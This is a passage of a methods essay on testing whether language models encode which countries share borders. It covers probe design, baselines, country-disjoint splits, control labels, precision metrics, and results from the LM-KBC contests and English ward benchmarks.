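True distance, taken from a map, may be far more accurate than anything in the vectors, so a border probe can predict borders less accurately than true distance does and still be detecting them. A researcher can also calculate decoded distance by training a coordinate probe on cities and landmarks, applying it to the country names, and measuring the distances between the predicted locations. Comparing the border probe with this baseline shows how much the model's own information about location can explain.

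The learned-distance probe contains this baseline as a special case. If the grid B holds the two rows of weights that predict latitude and longitude, then ‖Bu − Bv‖² is the squared distance between the two decoded positions, in degrees. A degree of longitude covers less ground towards the poles, so three-dimensional positions on a globe work better. With either kind of coordinates, if a learned distance in 64 dimensions does no better than the distance between decoded positions, the probe has detected nothing beyond location.

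Researchers may also be able to decode a place's location without access to a model's inner layers. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds geographic signals by projecting a model's output embeddings, the vectors that some companies supply through a paid interface. Researchers could use these embeddings to build a rough version of the decoded-distance baseline for closed models.

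Counts of joint mentions need to be corrected for chance, which pointwise mutual information (PMI) does. If the United States appears in 200,000 of a million documents, China in 50,000 and both in 20,000, the PMI is log 2, or 0.7, because chance alone would give 10,000 joint mentions. If Benin appears in 500 of them, Togo in 400 and both in 100, the PMI is log 500, or 6.2, because chance would give 0.2. Raw counts would rank the United States and China far above Benin and Togo, although only Benin and Togo share a border. PMI is unreliable for very rare names, where one document can change it a lot, and a count of "Georgia" will mix the country with the American state.

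For static embeddings, the vectors of Wikipedia articles are the better choice because they avoid this mixing. They are much shorter than Llama-2-7B's vectors, so a fair comparison also runs the probe on Llama's vectors after compressing them to the same length, 300 numbers. In Barenholtz's coordinate test, that compression lowered Llama's R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. Of the baselines in the table, the 2021 study included only static embeddings.

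### What a remaining advantage would show

A probe might beat each baseline separately and still contain nothing new, if it combines a little of each. The stricter test puts them all into one logistic regression and adds the probe's score s(A, B) at the end:

log-odds of a border = b₀ + b₁·log(distance) + b₂·log(area A × area B) + b₃·region + b₄·language + b₅·PMI + γ·s(A, B)

The regression can include the decoded distance and the static-embedding probe's score in the same way. If γ is clearly above zero and the full regression predicts new pairs better than the one without s, the vectors contain information about the pair that the other terms miss. The scores used to fit γ have to come from pairs that the probe didn't train on, because overfitting to the training labels would inflate γ.

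If Llama's vectors predict shared borders better than region, distance and size do, that supports the claim that the vectors encode borders. Outperforming static embeddings would support a separate claim, that the language model adds something to word association. If static vectors are as reliable as Llama's at classifying Lithuania–Poland as bordering and Estonia–Lithuania as not, both may encode borders, but the information was already available from word statistics. Countries that share a border may also be mentioned together more often than equally close countries that don't. PMI would then carry information about borders, and controlling for it would remove part of what the researcher wants to find.

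Even if a probe predicts borders better than all the variables in the regression, several explanations remain possible. The vectors might encode the countries' outlines or a list of neighbours. They might also encode things that borders cause, such as customs disputes, refugee crossings and shared rivers, which correlate with borders more closely than distance does. Encoding these effects is hard to separate from encoding the border itself, and a researcher could reasonably count it either way. Testing unlikely borders helps somewhat to narrow the explanations. Russia and North Korea share only a short stretch of river, and Spain borders Morocco only at small Spanish territories on the African coast. If a probe classifies these pairs as bordering without having trained on them, and rejects equally distant pairs that don't touch, location and culture are poor explanations and a stored list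 of neighbours becomes a better one.

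## Test splits, control labels and scores

Even if a probe never trained on the pair Spain–Morocco, it can classify that pair correctly using what it learned from the labels of other pairs that include Spain or Morocco. How much a score shows about the vectors therefore depends on the test split, the control labels and the metric.

### What a random split gives away

Suppose a dataset contains the 307 borders between UN members and 307 random non-bordering pairs, and a researcher puts a random fifth of the pairs in the test set. Most of each country's pairs end up in the training data, so the probe can learn that "yes" is usually right for Germany and "no" for Malta, without any information about where either country is.

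Levy, Remus and colleagues call this lexical memorization in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015). They studied classifiers that take two word vectors and predict whether one word implies the other, as "cat" implies "animal". A classifier that trains on many positive pairs ending in "animal" can learn to accept anything paired with "animal". To measure this, they trained a classifier on the identity of the second word alone. On the largest of their five datasets, it scored 0.960 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed pairs and false alarms, and adding word vectors didn't improve the score. On the other four, the vectors added 0.07 to 0.16. When no word appeared in both training and test pairs, the best score on the largest dataset fell to 0.665.

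Test borders can also be inferred from training borders. A border that ends inland usually ends at a third country, which touches both of the others. As a result, 282 of the 307 borders are between countries that share a neighbour, compared with at most 4.5% of non-bordering pairs. A rule can therefore predict borders without using vectors, by answering "yes" if some third country borders both members of the pair in the training data. With a random 80% of the pairs in training, the rule finds about 73% of the test borders and wrongly accepts fewer than 3% of the random negatives. Its accuracy is about 85%, which is within the range of the 2021 probes.

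A flexible probe could approximate this rule if it can distinguish the countries, although about 490 training pairs may be too few for a good approximation. An additive baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, because an additive probe can't express the rule.

### Splitting by country

A country-disjoint split fixes this by ensuring that no country in a test pair appears in any training pair. The common-neighbour rule then can't be applied to the test pairs, and memorising "yes" for Germany doesn't help either.

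Biologists who predict which proteins bind to each other have the same problem. In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (2012), Park and Marcotte sorted test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in the training data. All seven methods they tried performed differently on the three classes. Under ordinary random splits, both proteins appeared in the training data for more than 99% of test pairs, but such pairs made up only 19.2% of all possible human protein pairs. Park and Marcotte recommend reporting a separate score for each class.

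In *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts (2013) measured AUROC on a simulated network of 1,565 genes. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.96 when both genes in a pair appeared in training, 0.88 when one did and 0.75 when neither did.

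A border probe can do better on a test pair if one of the countries appeared in its training data, because similar countries have similar vectors. *Relational Word Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2019) cites a case in which a model accepted both Berlin and Moscow as the capital of Germany because their vectors were alike. A probe trained on France–Belgium could likewise accept France–Netherlands.

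Country-disjoint splits discard a lot of data. If a researcher holds out a random 20% of countries, about 4% of borders (0.2 × 0.2) have both countries in the test set, which is about 12 borders out of 300. Another 32% join a training country to a test country, and the probe can't train on those either. Levy and colleagues lost about half of each dataset this way. The table gives the expected numbers for the 307 borders between UN members.

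| What the researcher holds out | Borders left for training | Borders with one country on each side | Test borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of pairs | 246 | Not applicable | 61 |
| Random 20% of countries | 195 | 100 | 12 |
| Random half of countries | 76 | 154 | 77 |
| Africa | 200 | 2 | 105 |
| Americas | 271 | 0 | 36 |
| Asia | 223 | 10 | 74 |
| Europe | 217 | 9 | 81 |
| South America only | 283 | 1 | 23 |

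Repeating the random 20% split tests more of the borders, but slowly. After 100 repeats, each border has been in the test set four times on average, and about five borders have never been in it. A grid is more efficient. Schrynemackers and colleagues divide the members of a network into groups and test the pairs that fall between two groups. For borders, a researcher can sort the 154 countries that have a land border into 14 groups of 11. The researcher holds out each group, and each combination of two groups, in turn, trains a probe on the remaining countries, and scores the pairs within the one group or between the two. This takes 105 probes. Each of the 11,781 possible pairs gets exactly one score, from a probe trained on neither country, and each probe has at least about 225 borders to learn from.

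*Instantiation* (2018) uses a related scheme for pairs such as George Washington and "President of the United States". It divides the test pairs into many folds and, for each fold, removes every training pair that contains one of the fold's members. In the extreme case, a researcher could train a new probe for each border, leaving out only the borders that involve either of its two countries. Each probe would train on an average of about 297 of the 307 borders. Training that many probes is slow if each is a large model but quick if each has a few hundred weights.

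### Holding out whole continents

Holding out a continent discards very few borders, because most borders lie within a single continent. South America has only 12 countries but yields 23 test borders, about twice as many as a random 20% of the world's countries would yield. When data has no such obvious groups, an algorithm can search for them. *RankAlign* (2025) treats word pairs as links in a network and splits it with the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, which searches for a division that cuts few links. This gives 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs, with no word appearing in both sets.

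This split also removes the region shortcut, since every test pair lies in the same region. But it is harder than a random country-disjoint split. Coordinate probes did worse than guessing on continents missing from their training data, and a border probe that relies on location could fail for the same reason. Success on an unseen continent would be strong evidence of a general rule for recognising borders. If the probe fails there but succeeds on unseen countries whose neighbours were in the training data, the result would be harder to interpret.

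Neither kind of split prevents a probe from using separate facts about each country. A probe that never trained on Malta can still detect from Malta's vector that the country is an island. In Levy and colleagues' largest dataset, a classifier that received only the second word's vector scored 0.637 even when the training and test sets shared no words, close to the best score of 0.665. They also recombined the words of true test pairs into false ones, such as "banana" with "animal". Across their classifiers, the acceptance rate for these false pairs was about 0.94 times the rate for true pairs. To test a border probe the same way, one can swap partners between true pairs, turning France–Spain and Kenya–Uganda into France–Uganda and Kenya–Spain.

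The countries used for tuning need to be separate from those used for training and testing. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) reports that when the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favoured settings that memorised, and results on new words were worse. Reporting a random split alongside the disjoint one is also useful, as *HyperLex* (2016) recommends for word pairs, because the gap between the two results shows how much the probe gains from countries it saw in training.

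### Random labels that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, came from memorising words. For their control task, they randomly gave each word one of the same 45 tags and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, so its highest expected score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

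A linear probe on ELMo vectors scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged. On a task about links between words, the larger network scored slightly higher with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

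Liétard and colleagues cite this method, but they shuffled the labels over pairs, so nothing a probe memorises in training helps it on the test pairs. Control accuracy therefore stays near 0.5 for any probe and any vectors, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Hewitt and Liang make the same distinction between their word-level labels and earlier experiments that randomised each example separately.

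The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a probe uses only the common-neighbour rule and scores 85% on a random split. Against shuffled labels, its selectivity is about 0.35, within the range of 0.30 to 0.37 from 2021. A different control keeps the border map but reassigns the country names at random, so that Iceland might take Germany's place in the network. The rule also scores 85% on these control labels, because the pattern of common neighbours is the same, so selectivity falls to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For pairs, that holds only if the control labels preserve the patterns a probe could exploit without that property.

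### Controls that keep part of the map

Reassigning names breaks the connection between a country's vector and its place on the map. Schrynemackers and colleagues get the same effect by keeping the network fixed and swapping its members' feature vectors. Rewiring instead changes the map by swapping partners between borders, as is done to make matched negatives, so that France–Spain and Poland–Ukraine become France–Ukraine and Poland–Spain. Every country keeps the same number of neighbours, but after a few thousand swaps little of the geography remains.

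| Control labels | What they preserve | What they destroy | What can still predict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled over pairs | Number of borders | Everything else | Nothing |
| Names reassigned worldwide | Shape of the network | Each country's neighbour count, region and location | Training labels for the same countries |
| Names reassigned within regions | Shape of the network and each country's region | Each country's neighbour count and its location within the region | Region, and training labels for the same countries |
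| Borders rewired worldwide | Each country's neighbour count | Location, region and most common neighbours | Neighbour count |
| Borders rewired within regions | Each country's neighbour count and region | Location within the region | Neighbour count and region |

Rewiring removes most common neighbours. Under a random split, a probe that relies on them therefore does well on the real map and badly on the rewired one, and this gap can be mistaken for evidence that the vectors encode borders. A country-disjoint split avoids the problem because the probe can't use common neighbours on either map.

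Some recent probing work on other topics uses control labels that keep one known shortcut and shuffle the rest. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the vectors at a position the same random label, which measures how much position can explain. Another, stricter control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. The probes still beat this stricter control on AUROC, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. The closest equivalent for borders is reassigning names within regions.

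*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the ideal model for one is a pure memorizer, so the task doesn't resemble the linguistic task it is meant to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated otherwise. The paper suggests that the vectors themselves may help with the control task, so a high control score needn't come from the probe alone.

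France's vector almost certainly identifies France, and a probe may use this to memorise random labels even if the vector also encodes France's borders. Low selectivity on a random split is therefore weak evidence that border information is missing. A country-disjoint split deals with memorisation more directly. Control maps are then mainly useful for showing how accurately a probe can predict borders from region and neighbour count alone.

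### From balanced accuracy to real precision

On balanced classes, a score of 85% sounds as though most of the predicted borders would be real. Whether they are depends on the base rate π, the share of real borders the probe finds (its recall, r) and the share of non-borders it wrongly accepts (f). Precision, the share of predicted borders that are real, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to all 18,528 pairs of UN members, where π is 1.66%.

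| Probe | Recall | Non-borders wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 15% | 85% | 8.7% |
| B | 71% | 1% | 85% | 54.5% |

Probe A finds 261 borders but also reports 2,733 that don't exist. Probe B finds 218 and reports 182 false ones. Both have the same accuracy on balanced classes, but Probe B would be far more useful for drawing a map. The 2021 paper gives only accuracy, so readers can't tell which kind of probe it describes.

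The conversion assumes that the test negatives are a random sample of non-borders. If half of them are nearby pairs that share no border, the researcher has to estimate f separately for near and distant pairs and weight each estimate by how common such pairs are among all non-borders. A small sample also makes the estimate of f imprecise. A probe that wrongly accepts none of 61 negatives could still accept almost 5% of all non-borders, or close to 900 false borders across the world. Non-borders are plentiful, so the simplest solution is to train on balanced classes and test on every held-out pair.

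Vylomova and colleagues also tested their word-relation classifiers on words not in the training data. Precision fell rapidly as they added random word pairs to the test set, up to five times its original size. Training on artificial negatives prevented most of this drop, but the classifiers then missed more true pairs.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing lists of different lengths. But it can hide many false positives, so average precision is more informative here. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each real border when all pairs are ranked by score. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, so 0.3 would be a good score on a list with a base rate of 0.017.

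Neighbour counts can inflate AUROC as well. In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 26 ways of predicting missing links on 90 networks. Multiplying the link counts of a pair's two members gave an average AUROC of 0.83 and ranked 13th. When they instead drew negative pairs from a list containing each member once for every link it has, the same method's AUROC fell to 0.54 and it ranked last. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) reports a similar fall on other networks, from 0.77 to 0.51. For borders, drawing negatives this way is a quick alternative to exchanging partners.

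### Ranking each country's neighbours

Another way to score a probe is to rank, for each country, all the others as possible neighbours. France has eight neighbours among UN members, so its score is the share of the eight highest-ranked candidates that are real neighbours. The probe's score is the average over all countries. Using a fixed number of candidates would unfairly lower the scores of countries with few neighbours. With ten candidates, for example, Portugal's score could not exceed 10%, because it has only one neighbour. Aiyappa and colleagues use a fixed 50 candidates and compensate by taking the higher of precision and recall.

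This score also detects additive probes, because they rank the candidates in the same order for every country. China and Russia will probably be near the top, which is right for Mongolia but wrong for Portugal.

In the grid of 14 groups, the scores for France's candidates come from several probes, so the scores must be comparable. Schrynemackers and colleagues found that pooling scores from different probes made very little difference in their work. The scores are more likely to be comparable if every training set has the same ratio of borders to non-borders.

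### Intervals for pairs that share a country

The usual margin of error assumes that test pairs are independent, but a poor vector for Russia could spoil all 14 of its borders at once. On average, each border shares a country with 8.6 others. If the errors on two such borders have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured recall is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of about

1 + 8.6ρ

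For a recall of 85% on 307 borders, the usual 95% margin of error is 4.0 percentage points either way, but it would be 6.6 points if ρ were 0.2. Nobody has measured ρ for borders, so it is better to estimate the margin from the data.

To do this, the researcher draws 154 countries at random from the 154, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. If France appears twice and Spain three times, France–Spain counts six times. The researcher recalculates the score with these weights, repeats the draw 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If errors are independent, this interval is somewhat too wide, which is safer than too narrow. To compare the score with a baseline, the researcher should calculate both scores on the same draws and give the interval for the difference between them.

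### A complete protocol

A researcher could run the whole test as follows. The numbers are for UN members and land borders.

1. Fix the date of the map, the list of countries and the definition of a border, and publish the labels. Keep the 154 countries that have a land border.
2. Put each name into several neutral sentences that don't mention a region. Take the model's vectors at a layer chosen in advance and average them into one vector per country before forming any pairs.
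3. Sort the countries at random into 14 groups of 11. For each group and each combination of two groups, train on the remaining countries and score the pairs left out.
4. Within each training set, set aside some countries for tuning. Compress the vectors to 20 numbers using the training countries alone, and try 50 if the tuning countries favour it.
5. Train on every border between training countries and an equal number of non-borders. Draw countries for the non-borders in proportion to their neighbour counts, and take at least half of the non-borders from within one region.
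6. Use a symmetric bilinear probe, which has 210 weights and a constant at 20 numbers per country, with a penalty on large weights.
7. Give the same training and test pairs to an additive probe and to baselines that use region and language, true distance, decoded distance, joint mentions and static embeddings.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on 100 maps with names reassigned within regions and 100 maps with borders rewired within regions. That is about 21,000 fits, but each one is small.
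9. Report average precision over all 11,781 pairs, the average share of each country's neighbours that the probe ranks highest, and the share of near non-neighbours that it wrongly accepts.
10. Resample countries 1,000 times to get an interval for each score and for the probe's lead over the strongest baseline.
11. Repeat the test with Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe held out in turn, and once with a random split of pairs. Report each result separately.
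12. Before looking at any test score, write down what would count as success. A reasonable standard is that the interval for the lead over the strongest baseline lies above zero, and that the probe's average precision on the real map beats its score on at least 95 of the 100 control maps of each kind.

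## What models answer when asked about borders

A model may correctly state borders that no pair probe can read. When asked "Does Latvia border Lithuania?", the model can combine the two names before it answers, whereas a pair probe has to use vectors computed separately for each country. A prompt that names the relation, such as "Latvia shares a border with", may also lead the model to a memorised list of neighbours, even if that list can't be read from the model's vector for Latvia in "He lives in Latvia".

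### Filling in the blank

Early tests used BERT, which learned from text by guessing hidden words. Researchers gave it a sentence with a blank and usually checked only its top guess. Since a country can have several neighbours, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, looked at the whole ranking. They took BERT-large's 500 most probable words for the blank and removed those that weren't countries. For each country, they then found the cut-off that gave the highest F1, which combines precision P with recall R:

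F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average was 0.73 with the best hand-written sentence, 0.66 with sentences that an earlier method had collected from text, and 0.76 with a prompt made of trained vectors instead of words. Punctuation also affected the results. "X and [blank] share a border" gave the best top guess without a full stop, right for 85% of countries, but the best full list with one.

These scores depend on knowing the ideal cut-off for each country. With a cut-off learned from other countries, F1 fell to about 0.55. Singhania and colleagues also tried to get the cut-off from BERT with the prompt "Italy borders a total of [blank] countries", but BERT almost always predicted a number above ten, and F1 was 0.31. When they used "Italy and France share a border? Answer: [blank]" to verify each candidate, BERT rated "yes" above "no" for nearly all of them. Precision was therefore 1.9%, about the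 same as accepting every country in the world, and F1 was 0.04.

### Listing a country's neighbours

The LM-KBC contests test whether newer models can list all of a country's neighbours. In 2025 every team had to use Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, without any outside source of facts. The table gives the results that Kalo and colleagues report for 67 test countries. The contest calculates all three scores for each country and then averages them, so the F1 column can't be calculated from the other two.

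| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine several reasoned answers | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Describe the country, then extract its neighbours | 0.948 | 0.828 | 0.865 |
| Add trained vectors to the reasoning | 0.817 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.768 | 0.813 | 0.703 |
| "LLM-as-a-judge" | 0.738 | 0.817 | 0.691 |
| "Prompt optimization" | 0.582 | 0.149 | 0.134 |

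*Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models* (Albert-Roulhac, 2026) describes the winning method. It starts with a few hand-written examples of reasoning towards an answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model used these to write many more, on subjects from the training data. Qwen3-8B then answered each question 20 times, with five such examples in the prompt, and a program combined the answers country by country.

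The baseline and the winning system both used Qwen3-8B with the same parameters, so the rise from 0.70 to 0.89 came from how the teams asked and how much computation they allowed. A low score on one direct question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information. The five examples could give away a few answers, since one about Germany also states a border of France, but they cover too few countries (about one in 40) to explain most of the gain.

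Listing neighbours is harder than the balanced test of 2021, because the model has to pick them out of all the world's countries. A pair probe with 92% precision and 89% recall over all pairs of UN members would wrongly accept about 0.12% of the pairs that don't share a border. Its accuracy on balanced classes with random negatives would be about 95%, against 87% for the best vectors in 2021. This conversion is approximate because the contest averages over countries, not pairs.

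Knowing only a country's region wouldn't be enough to produce lists this precise, since only about 5% of same-region pairs share a border. Distance could explain more, but how much is unknown because the test has no baseline that lists the nearest countries. Memorisation is another possible explanation, since encyclopedia articles often name a country's neighbours in a single sentence. The scores show that Qwen3-8B can state most borders, but they don't show whether it recalls them as lists or works them out from locations.

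For 2026, AKBC allowed multi-step systems and any open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters in total. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 September, but no border scores from that edition appear to be public yet. There also seems to be no published border test of the strongest current models. Those models would very probably do better than Qwen3-8B, and many of their remaining errors might come from disputed labels.

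### When the right answer is "none"

For a country without a land border, such as Mauritius, the correct list is empty. The LM-KBC contest gives an empty answer full precision even if it is wrong, as its 2024 baselines show. One model gave 100 empty answers to questions about the number of episodes in television series, and scored 1 for precision, 0 for recall and 0 for F1.

The rule for recall can be inferred from the 2025 baseline's scores on the cities where people died. Its precision and F1 were both 0.08, but its recall was 0.65. Because each person has at most one city of death, these scores are possible only if the baseline was exactly right about 8 of the 100 people and had full recall but zero precision on another 57. An answer can have full recall and zero precision only when the correct answer is empty, so recall must count as full in those cases. Applied to borders, the rules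 are as follows.

| Correct answer | System's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No neighbours | One or more countries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One or more neighbours | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A system that always answers "none" would have perfect precision and an F1 equal to the share of test countries without a land border. At most 10 of the 67 countries can be borderless, because each one adds 1 to the sum of recalls whatever the system answers, and the weakest 2025 entry had an average recall of 10/67. Always answering "none" would therefore give an F1 of at most 0.149. The weakest entry scored 0.134.

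Recognising islands thus raises scores much less here than in a balanced test of pairs, where it can give an accuracy of 68% to 79%. But islands still affect the ranking of systems, because giving Mauritius one false neighbour lowers a system's score as much as missing all of China's neighbours.

It isn't clear that the 2024 baselines gave credit for correct empty answers. BERT-large had a recall of zero on companies' stock exchange listings, although the organisers say that some companies are unlisted. Under the 2025 rule, each unlisted company would have raised that recall, so either the 2024 validation set contained none or the script treated them differently. The rule for empty answers could matter for borders, where Llama-2-7B gave 19 empty answers and BERT-large gave one. BERT-large had the higher F1 when averaged over countries (0.49 against 0.43), but Llama-2-7B scored higher when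 all the answers were pooled (0.57 against 0.53).

In the 2022 contest, GPT-3 wrongly named Trinidad and Tobago as a neighbour of Barbados, partly because of the prompt. Alivanistos and colleagues gave GPT-3 four solved examples before each question, two of them about islands. The example for Dominica listed Venezuela, a maritime neighbour, and the one for Fiji listed no neighbours. Naming Trinidad and Tobago was a reasonable way to follow the Dominica example.

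GPT-3's other errors on islands also involve nearby places. For Cuba, it added the Bahamas, Haiti, Jamaica and the Turks and Caicos Islands to the official answer, the United States. For Bahrain, it correctly gave Saudi Arabia but replaced Iran with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If the question had been about land borders, every country it named would have been wrong. The answers suggest that GPT-3 relied on proximity when a country had no land neighbours, but three cases chosen to illustrate failures can't show how often this happened.

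Alivanistos and colleagues also tested two ways of writing "no neighbours" in the examples. For borders, an empty list gave an F1 of 0.77 and the word "None" gave 0.75, but "None" worked better for three of the other four relations with empty answers. They then asked GPT-3 to label each of its own answers as true or false. This improved the results for five relations but not for borders, so they left the step out there.

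### Questions about English wards

Two recent studies tested language models on borders between electoral wards in English cities. In *GeoBenchmark*, Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues (2026) covered 809 wards and 4,480 border relations computed from official outlines. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions and three-option multiple-choice questions.

| Border questions | Random guessing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
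|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Multiple choice | 33% | 63.6% | 55.7% |

Both models scored below chance on the yes-or-no questions. This may be partly due to a tendency to answer "no", which Llama did for 75% of all yes-or-no questions in the benchmark. The false border questions may also have misled the models. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues made them by taking true statements that a ward lies within a district and replacing "within" with "borders". This produced questions like "Does Dodworth border Barnsley?", where Dodworth is part of Barnsley. A model that associates the two places could wrongly answer "yes". The yes-or-no questions don't include pairs of nearby wards that don't touch, which are the most useful kind of negative pair.

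The multiple-choice scores are well above chance, but they have two problems. Across the whole benchmark, Llama chose the first option 54% of the time and Mistral 57%, although the correct answers were evenly spread. The hardest wrong options, as the paper describes them, have the same relation to the place in question, so in a border question they would also be correct.

The other study, by Radouane and colleagues, used 506 of these wards and eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-8B, was also the model used in the 2025 contest. It answered 48% of the yes-or-no questions about wards correctly, yet the contest baseline drew largely correct lists of national neighbours from it. The ward questions also cover direction, distance and containment, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Still, failure on wards is weak evidence of failure on countries, because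 few texts mention which wards touch and many mention national borders. Singhania and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT, whose best F1 was 0.76 for countries and 0.26 for states and provinces.

### A question and its negation

If a model knows that two wards touch, it should say "yes" to "Does X border Y?" and "no" to "Is X not bordering Y?". Radouane and colleagues paired every question with its opposite in this way and counted how often a model got both right. They call this share consistency. It is easier to interpret alongside accuracy. The correct answers in a pair are always opposite, so a model that gives the same answer twice gets exactly one of them right. If a is the accuracy and C is the consistency, then

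share of pairs with the same answer twice = 2(a − C)

A model that always says "no" has 50% accuracy and zero consistency, while one that guesses at random has 50% accuracy and 25% consistency. The table shows the formula's results for four of the models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | Consistency | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
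| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 55.0% | 25.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 61.6% | 40.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 48.0% | 10.8% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 62.3% | 41.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.2% | 20.8% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 62.7% | 40.0% | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 49.1% | 0.3% | 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 56.1% | 30.7% | 51% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B almost always gave the same answer to a question and its opposite, so its 49% accuracy is not evidence of what it knows about geography. Only Llama's consistency exceeded the 25% expected from guessing, and only slightly.

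Radouane and colleagues describe written reasoning as largely ineffective. Their multiple-choice results fit that description, since it lowered the accuracy of seven of the eight models, but it raised the consistency of all eight on yes-or-no questions. As in the LM-KBC contest, the yes-or-no answers improved with more computation and no change to the models' parameters.

GeoBenchmark also found low consistency, at 14.5% for Llama and 21.0% for Mistral. Each model gave the same answer to a question and its opposite about half the time. When a model's two answers differed, both were wrong more often than both were right.

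All these figures combine several relations, and the border questions from Radouane and colleagues have a further problem. Their procedure builds yes-or-no questions only from pairs of wards that touch, so the answer to "Does X border Y?" is always "yes", and "no" is correct only when the question contains "not". A program that looked for "not" would get every one of these questions right without any information about the wards. A model that encoded all the borders could still fail because it handles negation badly. "Is X not bordering Y?" is also ambiguous, since a person might answer "yes" to mean that X does not border Y.

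A better test would ask about pairs of places that share a border and nearby pairs that don't, with and without negation. For example, it would ask whether Latvia borders Lithuania, whether Estonia borders Lithuania, and the negation of each. A model then couldn't score well by always answering "yes" or always "no", or by basing its answer only on whether the question contains "not".

### What the near-perfect probe detects

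The linear probes that Radouane and colleagues trained on the Llama and Qwen models were more than 99.9% accurate at identifying a question's type. Their input is the average of the vectors for all the tokens in a question, and their output is one of seven types:

type = the most probable class in softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the averaged vector, and softmax turns the seven scores into probabilities. The types are direction, distance, topology (which covers borders and containment) and the four combinations of these. Since the label doesn't depend on whether the relation holds, "Does France border Spain?" and "Does France border Uganda?" would both count as "topology". A simple search for words such as "border", "close" and "north" would assign the same labels.

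In one harder version of the test, the probe was trained on questions with "within" and then classified questions with "borders". Words for direction and distance were held out in the same way. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for the Llama and Qwen models, which suggests that their vectors group related spatial words together, but this is a finding about the meaning of the words rather than about the places. When the wards came from a different part of England, accuracy fell to 76%, so the probe must have relied partly on something other than the relation words.

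The probe's score is also a poor predictor of how well a model answers. The probe scored only 53% to 58% on the standard test for the three Mistral models, but those models answered the yes-or-no questions about as accurately as the others.

Other probes in the same study come closer to testing knowledge because they predict the correct answer to a question from the question's vector. They were about 81% accurate on yes-or-no questions for the Llama and Qwen models. But about 44% of the questions in that dataset involve borders or containment, where the word "not" reveals the answer. A probe that got all of those right would need only about 66% accuracy on the rest to reach 81%. To test knowledge of borders, a probe would have to predict whether the relation holds for new pairs of places, with the same wording for true and false cases.

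### Swapping the two countries

Bordering is symmetric, so "Does Latvia border Lithuania?" and "Does Lithuania border Latvia?" have the same answer. Many pair probes give the same score in both orders by design, but a language model's answers can differ because it processes the names in sequence and its training text may state the border more often in one direction. For example, texts about Andorra nearly always mention that it borders France, while texts about France can easily leave out Andorra.

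No published study appears to have tested systematically whether models answer questions about borders consistently when the two places are swapped. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues swapped the places in some questions about direction and containment to create false statements. They didn't do this for borders because the swap leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is the property a consistency test needs. GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers built from a language model's own statements, lists France and Germany each as a neighbour of the other, but one famous border is little evidence about the rest.

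A researcher could easily test whether a model recalls borders from both sides by asking it for every country's neighbours and counting the borders that appear in only one of the two countries' lists. If the model leaves out 11% of neighbours, about as many as the winning system of 2025 did, and the omissions are independent, then 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, of borders would appear in only one list. A much lower figure would mean that the model tends to miss the same borders from both sides. A higher figure would suggest that recall depends on which country the question names.

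Yes-or-no questions allow a closer comparison with a pair probe. Instead of recording only the answer, the researcher can use the model's probabilities as a score:

s(A, B) = log p(yes) − log p(no)

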